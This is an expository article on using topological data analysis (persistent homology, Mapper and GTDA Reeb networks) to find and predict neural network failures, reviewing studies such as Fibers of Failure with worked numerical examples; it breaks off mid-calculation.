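# Topological data analysis as a way to map where neural networks fail

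## Activation space, failure neighbourhoods and the two main topological tools

Topological data analysis (TDA) is a set of methods for describing the shape of a cloud of points, including how many separate clumps it has, how they connect, and whether there are holes. Chazal and Michel (2017), in *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis*, trace the field to work in computational geometry and algebraic topology in the early 2000s. Biologists, chemists and materials scientists have since used it on data with too many coordinates to plot.

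From the late 2010s, researchers also applied topological data analysis to neural networks. A network converts each input into a long list of numbers on the way to its answer, so a test set becomes a cloud of points, some of which represent inputs the network gets wrong. If those points are close together, a description of the cloud's shape might show where the model fails, and might give some warning about new inputs that land in the same place. Most of this work relies on two tools: persistent homology, which summarises the cloud's clumps and holes at every scale, and Mapper, which draws the cloud as a small graph.

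### From an input to a point

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. For a given input, a layer's outputs are the coordinates of a point in that layer's activation space. The last hidden layer of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 512 outputs, so every photograph becomes a point in 512 dimensions. Studies of classifiers usually use the last hidden layer, which comes just before the network picks a class.

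With a language model, researchers must also choose which token's activations to use, because the model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and each token has its own activations at every layer. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used the activation at the final token of the question, before the model had written any of its answer. Other researchers use an embedding, a similar list of numbers that a separate model computes from the text. An embedding gives each question a position but contains no information about how the model under test processed it.

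A failure neighbourhood is a region of activation or embedding space where a model's error rate is well above its average. People usually argue that errors cluster this way because similar inputs get similar activations, so a model that mishandles one kind of input will mishandle its neighbours too. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) searches for such regions by placing an adjustable ball in the last hidden layer. Each point x gets the weight max(1 − τ‖x − μ‖², 0), where μ is the ball's centre and τ controls its width. An optimiser moves and resizes the ball to maximise the weighted average loss, while keeping the total weight to at least 2% of the data for images and 5% for everything else.

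For a classifier that predicted gender from faces, one ball contained faces in profile and another contained mostly young children. For a sentiment classifier trained only on English text, the first ball contained Amazon reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative.

This is decent evidence that some errors form clusters people can recognise, but the optimiser returns a high-loss region whether or not it is meaningful, and a person has to decide what the examples in it have in common. d'Eon and colleagues found the results on a question-answering benchmark and on chest X-rays more ambiguous. Nearly all the individual reviews with the highest loss were mislabelled in the dataset (a complaint with a four-star rating, say), and there is no reason to expect errors of that sort to form a neighbourhood.

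### Grouping errors, predicting them and detecting unfamiliar inputs

People often confuse three tasks that need different information. Grouping known errors starts with a labelled test set, so the team knows which inputs the model got wrong and can look for what they have in common. Predicting failure means scoring how likely the model is to get a new input wrong, before anyone knows the right answer. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, regardless of the model's answer.

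*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) formally distinguishes a model's scope from its in-distribution domain. If f is the model and Ω is the function that gives the right answer, the scope is the set of inputs x with f(x) = Ω(x). A perfect failure predictor flags exactly the inputs outside this set. Retraining the model changes its scope but not the in-distribution domain, which depends only on the training data.

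Their examples come from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a ResNet-34 classifier. Brightening a picture of a cat by a factor of four washes it out badly, and the classifier still answers "cat": an OOD input with a right answer. A picture of a frog from the ordinary test set, with no alteration, gets the wrong label. The classifier's accuracy was 93.7% on the original images and 37.9% at the strongest brightening. (At a factor of two it was 80.4%, and it is hard to say whether those images should count as OOD.)

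Suppose the classifier receives 1,000 original images and 1,000 strongly brightened ones. At those accuracies, it makes 63 errors on the originals and 621 on the brightened ones. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector rejects all the brightened images and none of the originals, so it catches 621 of the 684 errors, but it also rejects 379 correct answers and misses the other 63 errors.

Guérin and colleagues ran the same kind of check on 27 OOD test sets and two network designs, using the known labels to simulate a perfect detector. When the OOD images belonged to classes the network had never learned, every rejection was justified because the network could not have classified them correctly. Even so, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. The median was lower still for altered images and for adversarial images, which are deliberately changed to fool the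 model. *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* (2024) makes the same distinction between the two problems and describes a second network that predicts the first one's mistakes on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

OOD inputs can also lie close to the training data in activation space, where distance-based detectors struggle to identify them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on only aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and the dogs' activations largely overlapped with the cats'. A standard distance score separated the dogs from images of the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

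Most of these studies report AUROC, also written AUC, which is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if a failure score gives 0.9 and 0.4 to two wrong answers, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three right ones, it ranks the wrong answer higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

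AUROC depends on what counts as a positive, so a score for detecting OOD inputs and a score for detecting wrong answers measure different things, even when they are equal. AUROC also doesn't account for how rare failures are. If a model fails on 2% of inputs, a detector that flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones will flag 16 wrong answers and 98 right ones out of 1,000 inputs.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues predicted failures without using topology. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for questions it got wrong, and drew a line from one average to the other. A new question's score is its position along that line. They tested six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, all now well behind the frontier. On unseen questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia collection, the scores achieved AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.83.

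The same line did little better than chance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (0.50 to 0.60). Lines fitted and tested within a single dataset gave decent results throughout, which suggests that right and wrong answers also separate in mathematics, but along a different direction. A classifier working from embeddings did slightly better on trivia for five of the six models, but worse for all six on questions about when notable people were born or which country a city is in.

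So a very simple method already extracts a good deal of information about failure from activation space, and any topological method proposed for predicting failures has to be compared with it rather than with guessing.

### Persistent homology

For a chosen distance ε, the Vietoris-Rips complex has an edge between any two points at most ε apart, a filled triangle wherever all three sides are present, a solid tetrahedron wherever all six edges are present, and so on in higher dimensions. Points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts are called simplices.

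At a given scale ε, H0 records the connected pieces of the complex and H1 records the loops that no triangles fill. Nobody knows the right ε in advance, so persistent homology increases it from zero and tracks how these features change. As ε grows, edges and triangles are added but never removed, so pieces merge, and loops form and later fill in. A feature's birth is the scale at which it appears, its death is the scale at which it disappears, and its lifetime is the difference. A persistence diagram plots each feature as a dot, with birth on the horizontal axis and death on the vertical. Dots near the diagonal represent short-lived features, which analysts usually treat as noise.

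The four corners of a square with sides of length 1 show the whole procedure.

| Scale | Complex | Pieces | Open loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ ε < 1 | four separate points | 4 | 0 |
| 1 ≤ ε < √2 | the points and the four sides | 1 | 1 |
| ε ≥ √2 | both diagonals, all triangles, the tetrahedron | 1 | 0 |

All four H0 features are born at 0. At ε = 1, the sides appear and join the four corners into one piece, so three H0 features die and the fourth never does. Three sides are enough to join the corners, and the remaining side closes a loop, which is an H1 feature born at 1. At ε = √2, about 1.414, the diagonals appear and triangles fill the loop, so it dies with a lifetime of about 0.414.

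Homology treats a loop as filled in, and so equal to zero, when the loop is the boundary of a set of triangles. The boundary of a triangle is the sum of its three edges, with edges counted by the rule 1 + 1 = 0. A square can be covered by two triangles that share a diagonal. When their boundaries are added, the diagonal occurs twice and cancels, which leaves the four sides of the square. The loop formed by those sides is therefore zero in homology.

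The three H0 deaths in the square equal the lengths of three of its sides, which form a minimum spanning tree, the set of links of least total length that connects all the points. In any point cloud, the finite H0 deaths are the edge lengths of its minimum spanning tree. They are also the distances at which single-linkage clustering, a method decades older than TDA, merges its clusters. A result based on H0 alone therefore uses information that single-linkage clustering also records. Only loops and higher-dimensional holes add to that information, and they take more computation.

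Stability theorems limit how much a persistence diagram can change when the data shift slightly. *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (Datta, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason to use the method. The diagram still depends on the units of the data. Doubling every coordinate doubles every birth, death and lifetime, so raw lifetimes from different layers or models are hard to compare.

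A more basic limitation for finding failures is that the diagram describes a whole batch of points and does not show which answers were wrong. To learn about errors, a researcher has to compare diagrams from different batches or see how adding a new point changes an existing diagram.

### Mapper

Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson (2007), in *Topological Methods for the Analysis of High Dimensional Data Sets*, introduced Mapper as a way of reducing a large cloud to a graph small enough to look at. The steps are these:

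1. Choose a lens (also called a filter), a function that gives every data point a number.
2. Cover the range of that number with overlapping intervals. This takes two settings, the length of the intervals and the amount of overlap.
3. For each interval, collect the points whose lens value falls inside it, and cluster those points by their distances in the original space. Every cluster becomes a node.
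4. Draw an edge between two nodes whenever their clusters share a point.

The overlap makes edges possible because a point whose lens value lies in two intervals ends up in two clusters. With less than 50% overlap, no point can fall in more than two intervals, so the output is a plain graph. The user chooses the clustering method.

*Fibers of Failure* (Carlsson, Vejdemo-Johansson and colleagues, 2020) uses the size of the model's error as the lens, which is the natural choice for mapping failures. The invented run below uses ten points in a two-dimensional activation space. The model chooses between two classes, and the error is 1 minus the probability it gives to the right class, so an answer is wrong when the error exceeds 0.5. The error intervals are low (0 to 0.4), middle (0.3 to 0.7) and high (0.6 to 1). Within each interval, single-linkage clustering joins points no more than 1.2 apart.

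| Point | Position | Error | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 0) | 0.05 | low |
| b | (1, 0) | 0.10 | low |
| c | (0, 1) | 0.15 | low |
| d | (1, 1) | 0.35 | low, middle |
| e | (2, 1) | 0.45 | middle |
| f | (3, 1) | 0.65 | middle, high |
| g | (4, 1) | 0.90 | high |
| h | (0, 2) | 0.35 | low, middle |
| i | (0, 3) | 0.65 | middle, high |
| j | (0, 4) | 0.95 | high |

The low interval holds a, b, c, d and h, which form one cluster. The middle interval splits into {d, e, f} and {h, i}, because d and h are about 1.41 apart. The high interval splits into {f, g} and {i, j}. Shared points then link the five nodes into a chain:

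{f, g} – {d, e, f} – {a, b, c, d, h} – {h, i} – {i, j}

The right answers sit in the middle, with a separate group of failures at each end. Clustering all ten points with the same 1.2 limit would have produced a single cluster and hidden this pattern. But clustering just the four wrong answers also gives {f, g} and {i, j}, without a lens or intervals. In this example, Mapper adds the connections between each group of failures and the inputs the model handles well. Raising the limit from 1.2 to 1.5 merges the two middle clusters and turns the chain into a Y, but both groups of failures remain.

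With an error lens, points with very different errors can't share a node, whatever their positions, so a graph that separates high-error nodes from low-error ones is no evidence that errors gather in activation space. Better evidence is whether the high-error points form a few tight clusters or scatter into many small ones. An error lens also requires the correct answers, so Mapper with this lens groups errors that are already known. Handling new inputs requires another method, such as a classifier that recognises members of each group, or a lens that doesn't depend on the correct answer, like the model's confidence.

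Two numbers help in judging whether a group is worth anyone's attention. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, define coverage as the group's share of all the model's errors, and error ratio as its number of wrong answers divided by its number of right ones:

coverage(G) = |G ∩ D_w| / |D_w|

error ratio(G) = |G ∩ D_w| / |G ∩ D_c|

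D_w is the set of inputs with wrong answers and D_c the set with right ones. (The paper swaps the two symbols when it introduces them, but the formulas only make sense this way round.) The error ratio is larger than the error rate whenever there are any errors. A ratio of 0.5 means one answer in three is wrong, and 0.33 means one in four.

In the ten-point example, the model makes four errors. The node {f, g} has a coverage of 2/4 and no finite error ratio, since it contains no right answers. Merging it with its neighbour gives {d, e, f, g}, which has the same coverage and an error ratio of 2/2 = 1. Either measure is easy to raise on its own, since selecting the whole dataset gives a coverage of 1 and selecting a single wrong answer gives an unlimited error ratio.

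Stringham and colleagues treat groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5 as worth teaching to users. The node {d, e, f} has one wrong answer and two right, so its ratio is exactly 0.5 and it qualifies. But the ten points together have four wrong answers and six right, a ratio of about 0.67, so the model does better on this node than it does overall. A fixed threshold picks out failure neighbourhoods only when the model is reasonably accurate overall.

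### What the nerve lemma guarantees

Mapper's mathematical backing comes from the nerve lemma, a classical theorem about collections of overlapping sets that cover a space. The nerve of such a cover has a dot for every set, an edge where two sets overlap, a filled triangle where three have a part in common, and so on. A Mapper graph is the nerve of its clusters with only the dots and edges kept. The lemma guarantees that a cover's nerve is homotopy equivalent to the original space, which implies that they have the same pieces, loops and higher holes.

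The guarantee requires every set, and every overlap among any number of the sets, to be either empty or contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point within itself. A disc is contractible, but a ring and a pair of separate discs are not. Mathematicians call a cover that meets this condition a good cover. *Equivariant Homotopy Interleaving and Persistent Whitehead Theorem* (2026) states the lemma in this form for open covers of a very broad class of spaces.

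A circle shows why the condition matters. If three arcs cover the circle, each overlapping the next, the nerve is three dots joined in a ring, so it has a loop like the circle. If two long arcs cover it instead, they overlap at both ends, so their intersection is two separate pieces. The nerve is then two dots joined by a single edge, which has no loop.

In persistent homology, this condition is often met automatically, because balls in Euclidean space and their overlaps are convex, and convex sets are contractible. The lemma therefore applies to the Čech complex, a close relative of Vietoris-Rips that joins points when the balls around them all share a common point. Chazal and Michel show that the Vietoris-Rips complex at scale α lies inside the Čech complex with balls of radius α, which lies inside the Vietoris-Rips complex at scale 2α. For the Čech complex, the lemma recovers only the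 shape of the union of balls. Whether that shape matches the region the data came from depends on how densely the points sample the region.

Mapper lacks this advantage. Its clusters are finite sets that represent unobserved connected regions, and the condition concerns the shape of the overlaps between those regions. In the ten-point example, each overlap contains one data point. In 512 dimensions, with perhaps a few dozen shared inputs, it is rarely practical to check that an overlap is a single piece without holes.

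Carlsson and colleagues write only that the cover "may well be" good if the lens and intervals are well chosen. The difficulty also arises outside neural networks. *A spectral sequence for parallelized persistence* (2011) notes that computational topologists often spend a lot of effort proving contractibility, and gives a version of the nerve lemma for homology alone that doesn't need explicit contractions.

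A loop or gap in a Mapper graph of activations is therefore a reason to read the inputs around it, but it is weak evidence about the shape of the activation space. The usual way of choosing settings weakens that evidence further. According to Chazal and Michel, small changes to the intervals can change the graph a great deal, and users commonly try a range of settings and keep the graph they find most informative. In the original Mapper paper, Singh and colleagues proposed the better practice of varying the coarseness and trusting mainly the features that persist.

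## Fibers of Failure: grouping a classifier's errors with Mapper

*Fibres of Failure* (Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson, 2018), a short preprint about misread digits, was an early attempt to run Mapper on a network's mistakes. In 2020, Carlsson and colleagues published a longer version with a second experiment on a steel furnace. They argue that a model can fail in several different ways, and that one adjustment fitted to all its errors often works worse than a separate adjustment for each kind. The name comes from mathematics, where a fibre is the set of inputs that a function sends to the same value. Here the function gives the size of the model's error on each input.

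The method has four steps:

1. Run Mapper with the prediction error as one of the lenses.
2. Divide the graph into groups of closely linked nodes with similar errors, either by hand or with a community detection algorithm, which looks for sets of nodes that have more links to each other than to the rest.
3. For each high-error group, train a classifier to recognise new inputs that resemble it.
4. Use these classifiers to correct the model's answers, or examine the members of each group to work out what went wrong.

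Cobalt, a commercial tool from BluelightAI, also searches for failure groups in the wrong answers of language models.

### The digit experiment

Carlsson and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 60,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It classified 99.05% of the 10,000 clean test images correctly. To produce failures, they flipped a random 25% of the pixels in each test image, and accuracy fell to 40.45%. They then shuffled the 20,000 clean and corrupted images together and made five splits, each with 16,000 images for building a graph and 4,000 held out.

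Each image became a point with 9,472 coordinates: 9,216 activations from the end of the convolutional part and 256 from two later layers of 128. They left out the ten output activations, which give the network's answer directly. The distance between two images x and y was

d(x, y) = √( Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / σᵢ² )

where σᵢ² is the variance of activation i. Dividing by the variance gives every activation about the same weight, so roughly 97% of a typical squared distance comes from the convolutional part. The layers closest to the answer have little influence on which images count as neighbours.

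There were four lenses: the first principal component (an image's position along the direction in which the activations vary most), the probability the network gave to its chosen digit, the probability it gave to the correct digit, and the correct digit itself. The probability of the correct digit is the measure of error, with low values meaning large errors. With several lenses, Mapper sorts the points into overlapping boxes instead of intervals. If a lens runs from a to b and the user asks for N intervals with overlap p, the s-th interval before trimming at the ends is

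[a + (s − 1 − p/2)Δ, a + (s + p/2)Δ], where Δ = (b − a)/N

For a probability with N = 10 and p = 0.5, the third interval runs from 0.175 to 0.325. The published protocol doesn't give N or p for either experiment, and it relies on a patented grouping algorithm in commercial software from Ayasdi, so the experiments would be difficult to repeat exactly.

The grouping algorithm first gives each edge a weight, which is stronger when the two nodes have similar average errors. It then builds a tree of possible groups by hierarchical clustering and chooses where to cut the tree using a modularity score, which compares the links inside groups with the number expected by chance. Carlsson and colleagues kept every group with at least 15 images and an accuracy below 99.05%. This is a very broad definition of failure, because a group of up to 105 images qualifies with a single wrong answer, whereas Stringham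 and colleagues' minimum error ratio of 0.5 requires at least one wrong answer in three.

Four of the five graphs produced 41 failure groups and the other produced 37. On average, the groups in a graph contained 4,937 of its 16,000 images, including about 62% of the corrupted ones. Carlsson and colleagues don't report how many of these images the network misread, so readers can't calculate the groups' coverage or error ratio.

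Only about 10 of the 4,937 grouped images were clean. The network made 95 mistakes on the clean test set, so each set of 16,000 should include about 76 of them. Even if the network misclassified all 10 clean images, the groups left out more than 85% of its ordinary errors. Mapper therefore grouped failures caused by the added noise and found few of the errors the network already made on clean images. Those errors may have been too few and too varied to form groups of 15.

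### Correcting the network's answers

For each failure group, Carlsson and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a probability of membership. When these classifiers assign a new image to a group, the correction layer replaces the network's answer with the group's correct digit. For example, if the network classifies a noisy five as an eight, but its activations resemble those of a group of misclassified fives, the correction layer changes the answer to five. Each group has a single correct digit because that digit was one of the lenses.

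Carlsson and colleagues tested the correction layer on the held-out folds and on another 10,000 corrupted images. In the preprint, they also tried two other classifiers: a linear support vector machine, which finds the widest gap between a group and the rest, and naive Bayes, which models each activation separately. The network alone scored 69.40% on the held-out folds and 41.14% on the additional images. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

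| Classifier | Held-out folds | Implied gain on their corrupted half | Further corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6.05 | about 12.0 | 18.43 |
| Support vector machine | 6.43 | about 12.8 | 19.33 |
| Naive Bayes | 3.93 | about 7.8 | 7.20 |

The third column is an estimate. About half of the held-out images (49.7%) were clean, and the network already read nearly all of those correctly. The logistic regression layer left them almost untouched, since only 0.21% of the images it picked out were clean. Nearly all of the 6.05 points must therefore come from the corrupted half, a gain of about 12 points on those images (6.05/0.503). The gain on the further corrupted images was about 1.5 times as large. With 10,000 images, random variation in an accuracy figure is around half a point, far too little to explain the difference.

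Reused digits may explain this, because the further images were the same 10,000 test digits with fresh noise. For about four in five of them, the images used to build a given graph and train its classifiers included another noisy copy of the same handwritten digit. A corrupted image in a held-out fold had no other noisy copy in the training set, though its clean original was usually there. Logistic regression with 9,472 inputs can easily memorise individual digits, especially since the best setting was the weakest of the seven penalties tried against overfitting.

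The naive Bayes result fits this explanation. Naive Bayes stores only an average and a variance for each activation in each group, so it can memorise much less, and its gain on the further images was no larger than on the held-out ones. But it also performed worse overall, so the result doesn't prove the explanation. Another possible explanation is that the classifiers had more training data in the second test, since Carlsson and colleagues retrained them for it. Splitting the data so that every copy of a digit stays on the same side would settle the question. For now, 12 points is the better estimate of how much the correction layer helps with unfamiliar digits, and even that may be slightly high, because the researchers chose the penalty using the same held-out folds.

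### Whether the correction needed Mapper

Carlsson and colleagues needed the correct labels for about 8,000 corrupted images in each split to build the correction layer. With those labels, they could have trained a single ten-class classifier on the same activations without Mapper. This is the obvious comparison, since the correction layer also predicts a digit from activations, but neither the preprint nor the paper includes it. The researchers also didn't test a version with one failure group per digit, which would have shown whether dividing each digit into about four groups helps.

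The 12-point gain is good evidence that the activations contain information about the correct digit that the network's output loses, and that a simple classifier can recover some of it. The gain is very little evidence of how much Mapper contributed.

Ordinary retraining might be a strong alternative to the logistic regression layer. Carlsson and colleagues took their noise method from the set of corrupted digits that Mu and Gilmer (2019) created in *MNIST-C*. A simple network trained on clean digits scored 95.20% on Mu and Gilmer's version of the noise, and 98.72% after further training on examples of it. That training removed almost three quarters of the errors, whereas the logistic regression layer removed about 31% on the further corrupted images. The two results aren't directly comparable because Mu and Gilmer's noise was much milder.

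Mu and Gilmer also found that training on 30 other corruptions, but not this one, raised accuracy on it only to 95.79%. They conclude that a test of unfamiliar inputs is no longer meaningful once a model has trained on the same corruptions. The same applies to the correction layer, which learned from labelled examples of the noise it was later tested on, so its results don't show how it would handle blur or fog.

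Similar correctors can be built without topology. *Fast Construction of Correcting Ensembles for Legacy Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues, 2018) groups a network's errors with k-means, an ordinary clustering method, and builds a linear classifier for each cluster. *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (2021) develops this design further.

### Three groups of misread fives

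Carlsson and colleagues also used the groups to investigate why the network failed, taking the digit five as an example. In one graph, the images of fives formed two separate pieces, from which they selected four groups with roughly constant error. The network classified most of the images in group 50 correctly and misclassified most of those in groups 30, 40 and 47.

In all three misread groups, the network gave eight the highest probability, averaging between 0.5 and 0.9. It still gave five a substantial probability only in group 30. In group 40, it also often gave some probability to two and three, which was less common in the other groups.

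To find out what had changed inside the network, "Fibers of Failure" compared each misread group with group 50 and picked the five neurons in a 128-neuron layer whose activations differed most. It then used saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a neuron. Neurons 24 and 81 seemed to respond to features of a five, neurons 89 and 99 to those of a three, and neurons 119, 122 and 124 to those of an eight. The maps for the last three neurons often highlighted noise that closed the open loops of a five, making it look more like an eight.

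A blank saliency map means that the neuron's output is zero for that image. Three of the neurons were among the five in every group, with these shares of blank maps:

| Neuron | Apparent feature | Group 30 | Group 40 | Group 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | five | 36.1% | 82.2% | 70.6% |
| 81 | five | 60.7% | 91.8% | 84.3% |
| 89 | three | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |

The errors plausibly occur because the noise often silences the neurons that detect fives while those for other digits stay active. The effect is weakest in group 30, where the network still assigns some probability to five. But the paper doesn't give the same percentages for group 50, so it is unclear how often neurons 24 and 81 are silent when the network classifies a five correctly. The neurons' roles are also a human interpretation of the maps.

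A table of correct digits against the network's answers would have shown that it confuses fives with eights, a mistake that Carlsson and colleagues call unsurprising. The groups also separate images where the network still gives five some probability from images where it gives five almost none. Part of that separation comes from the lenses, which sorted the images by the probability of the correct digit. The neuron-level differences are more informative, since nobody chose them in advance.

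### The steel furnace

The second experiment used data from an electric arc furnace, which melts scrap to make steel. A network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons predicted how much electrical energy each batch would use. Carlsson and colleagues built the graph from the 9,533 batches in the network's training data and tested the corrections on 2,384 later ones. They represented each batch by 48 values describing the process, such as the weight of each raw material, the chemical composition and the time spent melting, rather than by the network's activations. The experiment is therefore evidence about the method but not about activation space.

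The lenses were the first principal component, the model's error and the true energy use. Mapper and the grouping algorithm produced 88 groups of at least 15 batches, containing 7,806 batches in total, or 82% of the data. There was no minimum error this time, so many of these groups can't be failures in any useful sense.

To correct a prediction, the classifiers subtract an average error instead of substituting a class. This only helps if the errors in a group mostly point the same way, so a classifier had to pass two checks. If E_g is the average error in the original group and E_t is the average error of all the training batches the classifier picks out, the two must have the same sign and satisfy

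|E_g − E_t| < |E_g|

Suppose a group's average error is 2,000 kWh. A classifier whose batches average 1,500 kWh passes, because subtracting that amount would leave the group off by only 500 kWh. One whose batches average 4,500 kWh fails, because the group would then be off by 2,500 kWh in the other direction.

The corrections raised R², the share of the variation in energy use that the model explains, from 0.50 to 0.56. The standard deviation of the error fell from 1,988 to 1,867 kWh per batch. That is an improvement of 121 kWh, about the effect of 300 kg less scrap, and Carlsson and colleagues say that errors in weighing the scrap could account for a difference of this size. The largest overestimate grew from 6,520 to 7,123 kWh. They also picked the classifier settings that did best on the test batches, which makes even this small gain look somewhat better than it should. (In the preprint,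 Carlsson and colleagues had mentioned a "significant improvement" for a different furnace model, which predicted temperature, but gave no figures for it.)

Inspecting the groups was more useful. Carlsson and colleagues took four large ones: two where the model overestimated energy use by an average of 2,160 and 2,350 kWh, and two where it underestimated by 2,740 and 2,970 kWh. For each process variable, they compared the group with all other batches using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

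D = max |U(x) − V(x)|

Here U(x) is the share of the group's batches with a value of at most x, and V(x) is the same share for the rest. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The five highest-scoring variables in each group had D values between 0.331 and 0.792, and two raw materials, labelled C and D, stood out in all four groups.

The model already received the weights of all seven raw materials as inputs, so its estimate of the effect of C and D seems to have been wrong. An engineer could start by examining how the model handles those two materials. Earlier work on such furnaces used SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction but doesn't identify the batches with the largest errors. However, comparing the worst-predicted batches with the rest, without any graph, might have identified the same two materials. Carlsson and colleagues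 also didn't revise the model to see whether handling C and D differently would reduce its errors.

### The true error as a lens

Both experiments used the correct answers to build the graph. In the preprint, Carlsson and colleagues present this as an advantage, writing that an error lens "guarantees" groups with similar errors. But any error lens separates inputs by error, wherever they lie in activation space, and the grouping algorithm uses the error again when it weights the edges. In the furnace paper, they remark on Mapper's ability to separate large overestimates from large underestimates, even though the signed error was one of the lenses.

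A simple control would be to shuffle the activations among the images, keep each image's label and error, and build the graph again. Any pattern that survived would come from the lenses. Neither version of the work reports such a control.

The results on held-out digits partly make up for this. The correction classifiers received only activations for new images, and they would have had nothing to learn from if the activations had been shuffled. Their 12-point gain therefore suggests that the failure groups occupy recognisable regions of activation space. However, those regions might be no more specific than "noisy five" or "noisy three", and the experiment can't show whether the several groups within each digit are distinct.

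A new image's error is unknown, so only the separate classifiers can handle it. The 2023 survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* describes a later alternative to Mapper that uses the network's own outputs, which are available for every input, as lenses.

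## Reeb networks: estimating errors without knowing the right answers

Liu, Dey and Gleich's *Topological structure of complex predictions* (2022; journal version 2023) introduced GTDA (graph-based topological data analysis), which builds a Mapper-style graph using a classifier's outputs as lenses. The graph maps the classifier's predictions, and GTDA estimates how likely each one is to be wrong. The estimate uses the training labels but doesn't need the right answers for the inputs it scores.

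The map is a Reeb network, named after the Reeb graph in topology. Given a function on a shape, the Reeb graph shrinks each connected piece on which the function is constant to a single point. If the shape is a ring standing on its edge and the function is height, most heights cut the ring in two places, so the Reeb graph is a loop. Mapper approximates this graph from a finite sample. A Reeb network does the same for many functions at once, usually the classifier's predicted probabilities for each class.

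### Why Mapper breaks up when there are many classes

With several lenses, Mapper needs a box for every combination of intervals, so ten lenses with ten intervals each produce 10¹⁰ boxes. Imagenette has 13,394 photographs from ten easily distinguished classes, so almost every box is empty and many of the rest hold very few images. Similar images often end up in different boxes, with too few images in the overlaps to connect them.

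Confident classifiers make this worse. Most of their probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so if the intervals have equal length, nearly all the data falls into those at the two ends. On Imagenette, Liu and colleagues tried to avoid this by using the network's scores before they are converted to probabilities. With ten intervals per lens and 10% overlap, Mapper still produced little more than one large piece per class. About 28% of the images were either in tiny pieces or dropped as noise during clustering. That run also used a different clustering method from GTDA, so the boxes may not be the only cause.

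### Building the network

GTDA starts from a graph that joins similar inputs. For Imagenette, Liu and colleagues took the output of the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, compressed its 2,048 coordinates to 128, and joined each image to the five with the most similar activations. The algorithm then has five steps:

1. Smooth the class probabilities by mixing each input's own probabilities with the average of its neighbours'.
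2. Within each group of inputs, find the class whose smoothed probability has the widest range. Cut that range at its midpoint and extend the lower half slightly, so that the halves overlap. Each connected piece of the graph within a half becomes a new group. Repeat until the groups are small enough or their probabilities barely differ.
3. Merge any group of five or fewer inputs into a neighbouring group with similar probabilities.
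4. Build a graph from the groups, as Mapper does from its clusters.
5. Link any piece of the network with five or fewer nodes to a nearby piece.

Each split uses a single lens and applies only to inputs that exist, so GTDA never has to fill a huge grid of boxes. The smoothing step repeats the following update five or ten times, with α = 0.5:

P(t+1) = (1 − α)P + αD⁻¹A P(t)

P is the table of class probabilities, with one row per input, and P(0) = P. The matrix A shows which inputs are neighbours, and the diagonal matrix D contains the number of neighbours each input has, so multiplying by D⁻¹A replaces each row with the average of its neighbours' rows.

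The invented example below has five photographs and two classes, cat and dog. Photographs a and e are in the training set and have labels.

| Photograph | Label | Neighbours | Probability of cat | After one smoothing step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | cat | b | 0.95 | 0.925 |
| b | none | a, c | 0.90 | 0.838 |
| c | none | b, d, e | 0.60 | 0.475 |
| d | none | c, e | 0.10 | 0.213 |
| e | dog | c, d | 0.05 | 0.200 |

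Without smoothing, the midpoint of the range is 0.50, and a split there puts c with a and b. Smoothing pulls c towards d and e. The midpoint moves to about 0.56, and c now falls in the lower half with d and e. (Step 3 would merge groups this small, so the example leaves it out.)

Liu and colleagues demonstrate the full procedure on a "Swiss roll", a toy dataset of 1,000 points along a spiral. The first split gave two pieces, the next round gave seven, and splitting ended with 247, many of them tiny. Steps 3 and 5 of GTDA then removed the fragments by imposing minimum sizes on the nodes and on the pieces of the network. A finished Reeb network lacks small fragments because of these settings, so their absence isn't evidence that the activation space is well connected.

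### The error estimate

The error estimate measures how well nearby training examples support the model's answer. GTDA first converts the Reeb network back into a graph of individual inputs. This graph keeps the original links between inputs that share a node and adds the links from step 5, but drops all other links. GTDA then spreads the training labels over the graph with an update much like the one it used for smoothing:

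F(t+1) = (1 − α)F(0) + αD⁻¹A F(t)

F has a row for each input and a column for each class. F(0) contains a 1 where a training example has that class as its label, and 0 everywhere else. A and D now describe the reduced graph. After 10 or 20 steps with α = 0.5, GTDA divides each row by its total, so that the support for the different classes adds up to 1. If ℓᵢ is the model's answer for input i, the estimated error is

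eᵢ = 1 − F(i, ℓᵢ)

The calculation is equivalent to a random walk that starts at the input and has a 50% chance of stopping before each move. Among the walks that stop at a training example, eᵢ is the share that stop at one whose label differs from the model's answer. Only one walk in eight lasts three moves or more, so the estimate depends mostly on the closest training examples.

In the five-photograph example, suppose that GTDA keeps every link and runs two steps. After one step, b has a score of 0.25 for cat, d has 0.25 for dog, and e has 0.5 for dog. In the second step, c receives half the average of its three neighbours' scores:

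cat: 0.5 × 0.25/3 ≈ 0.042

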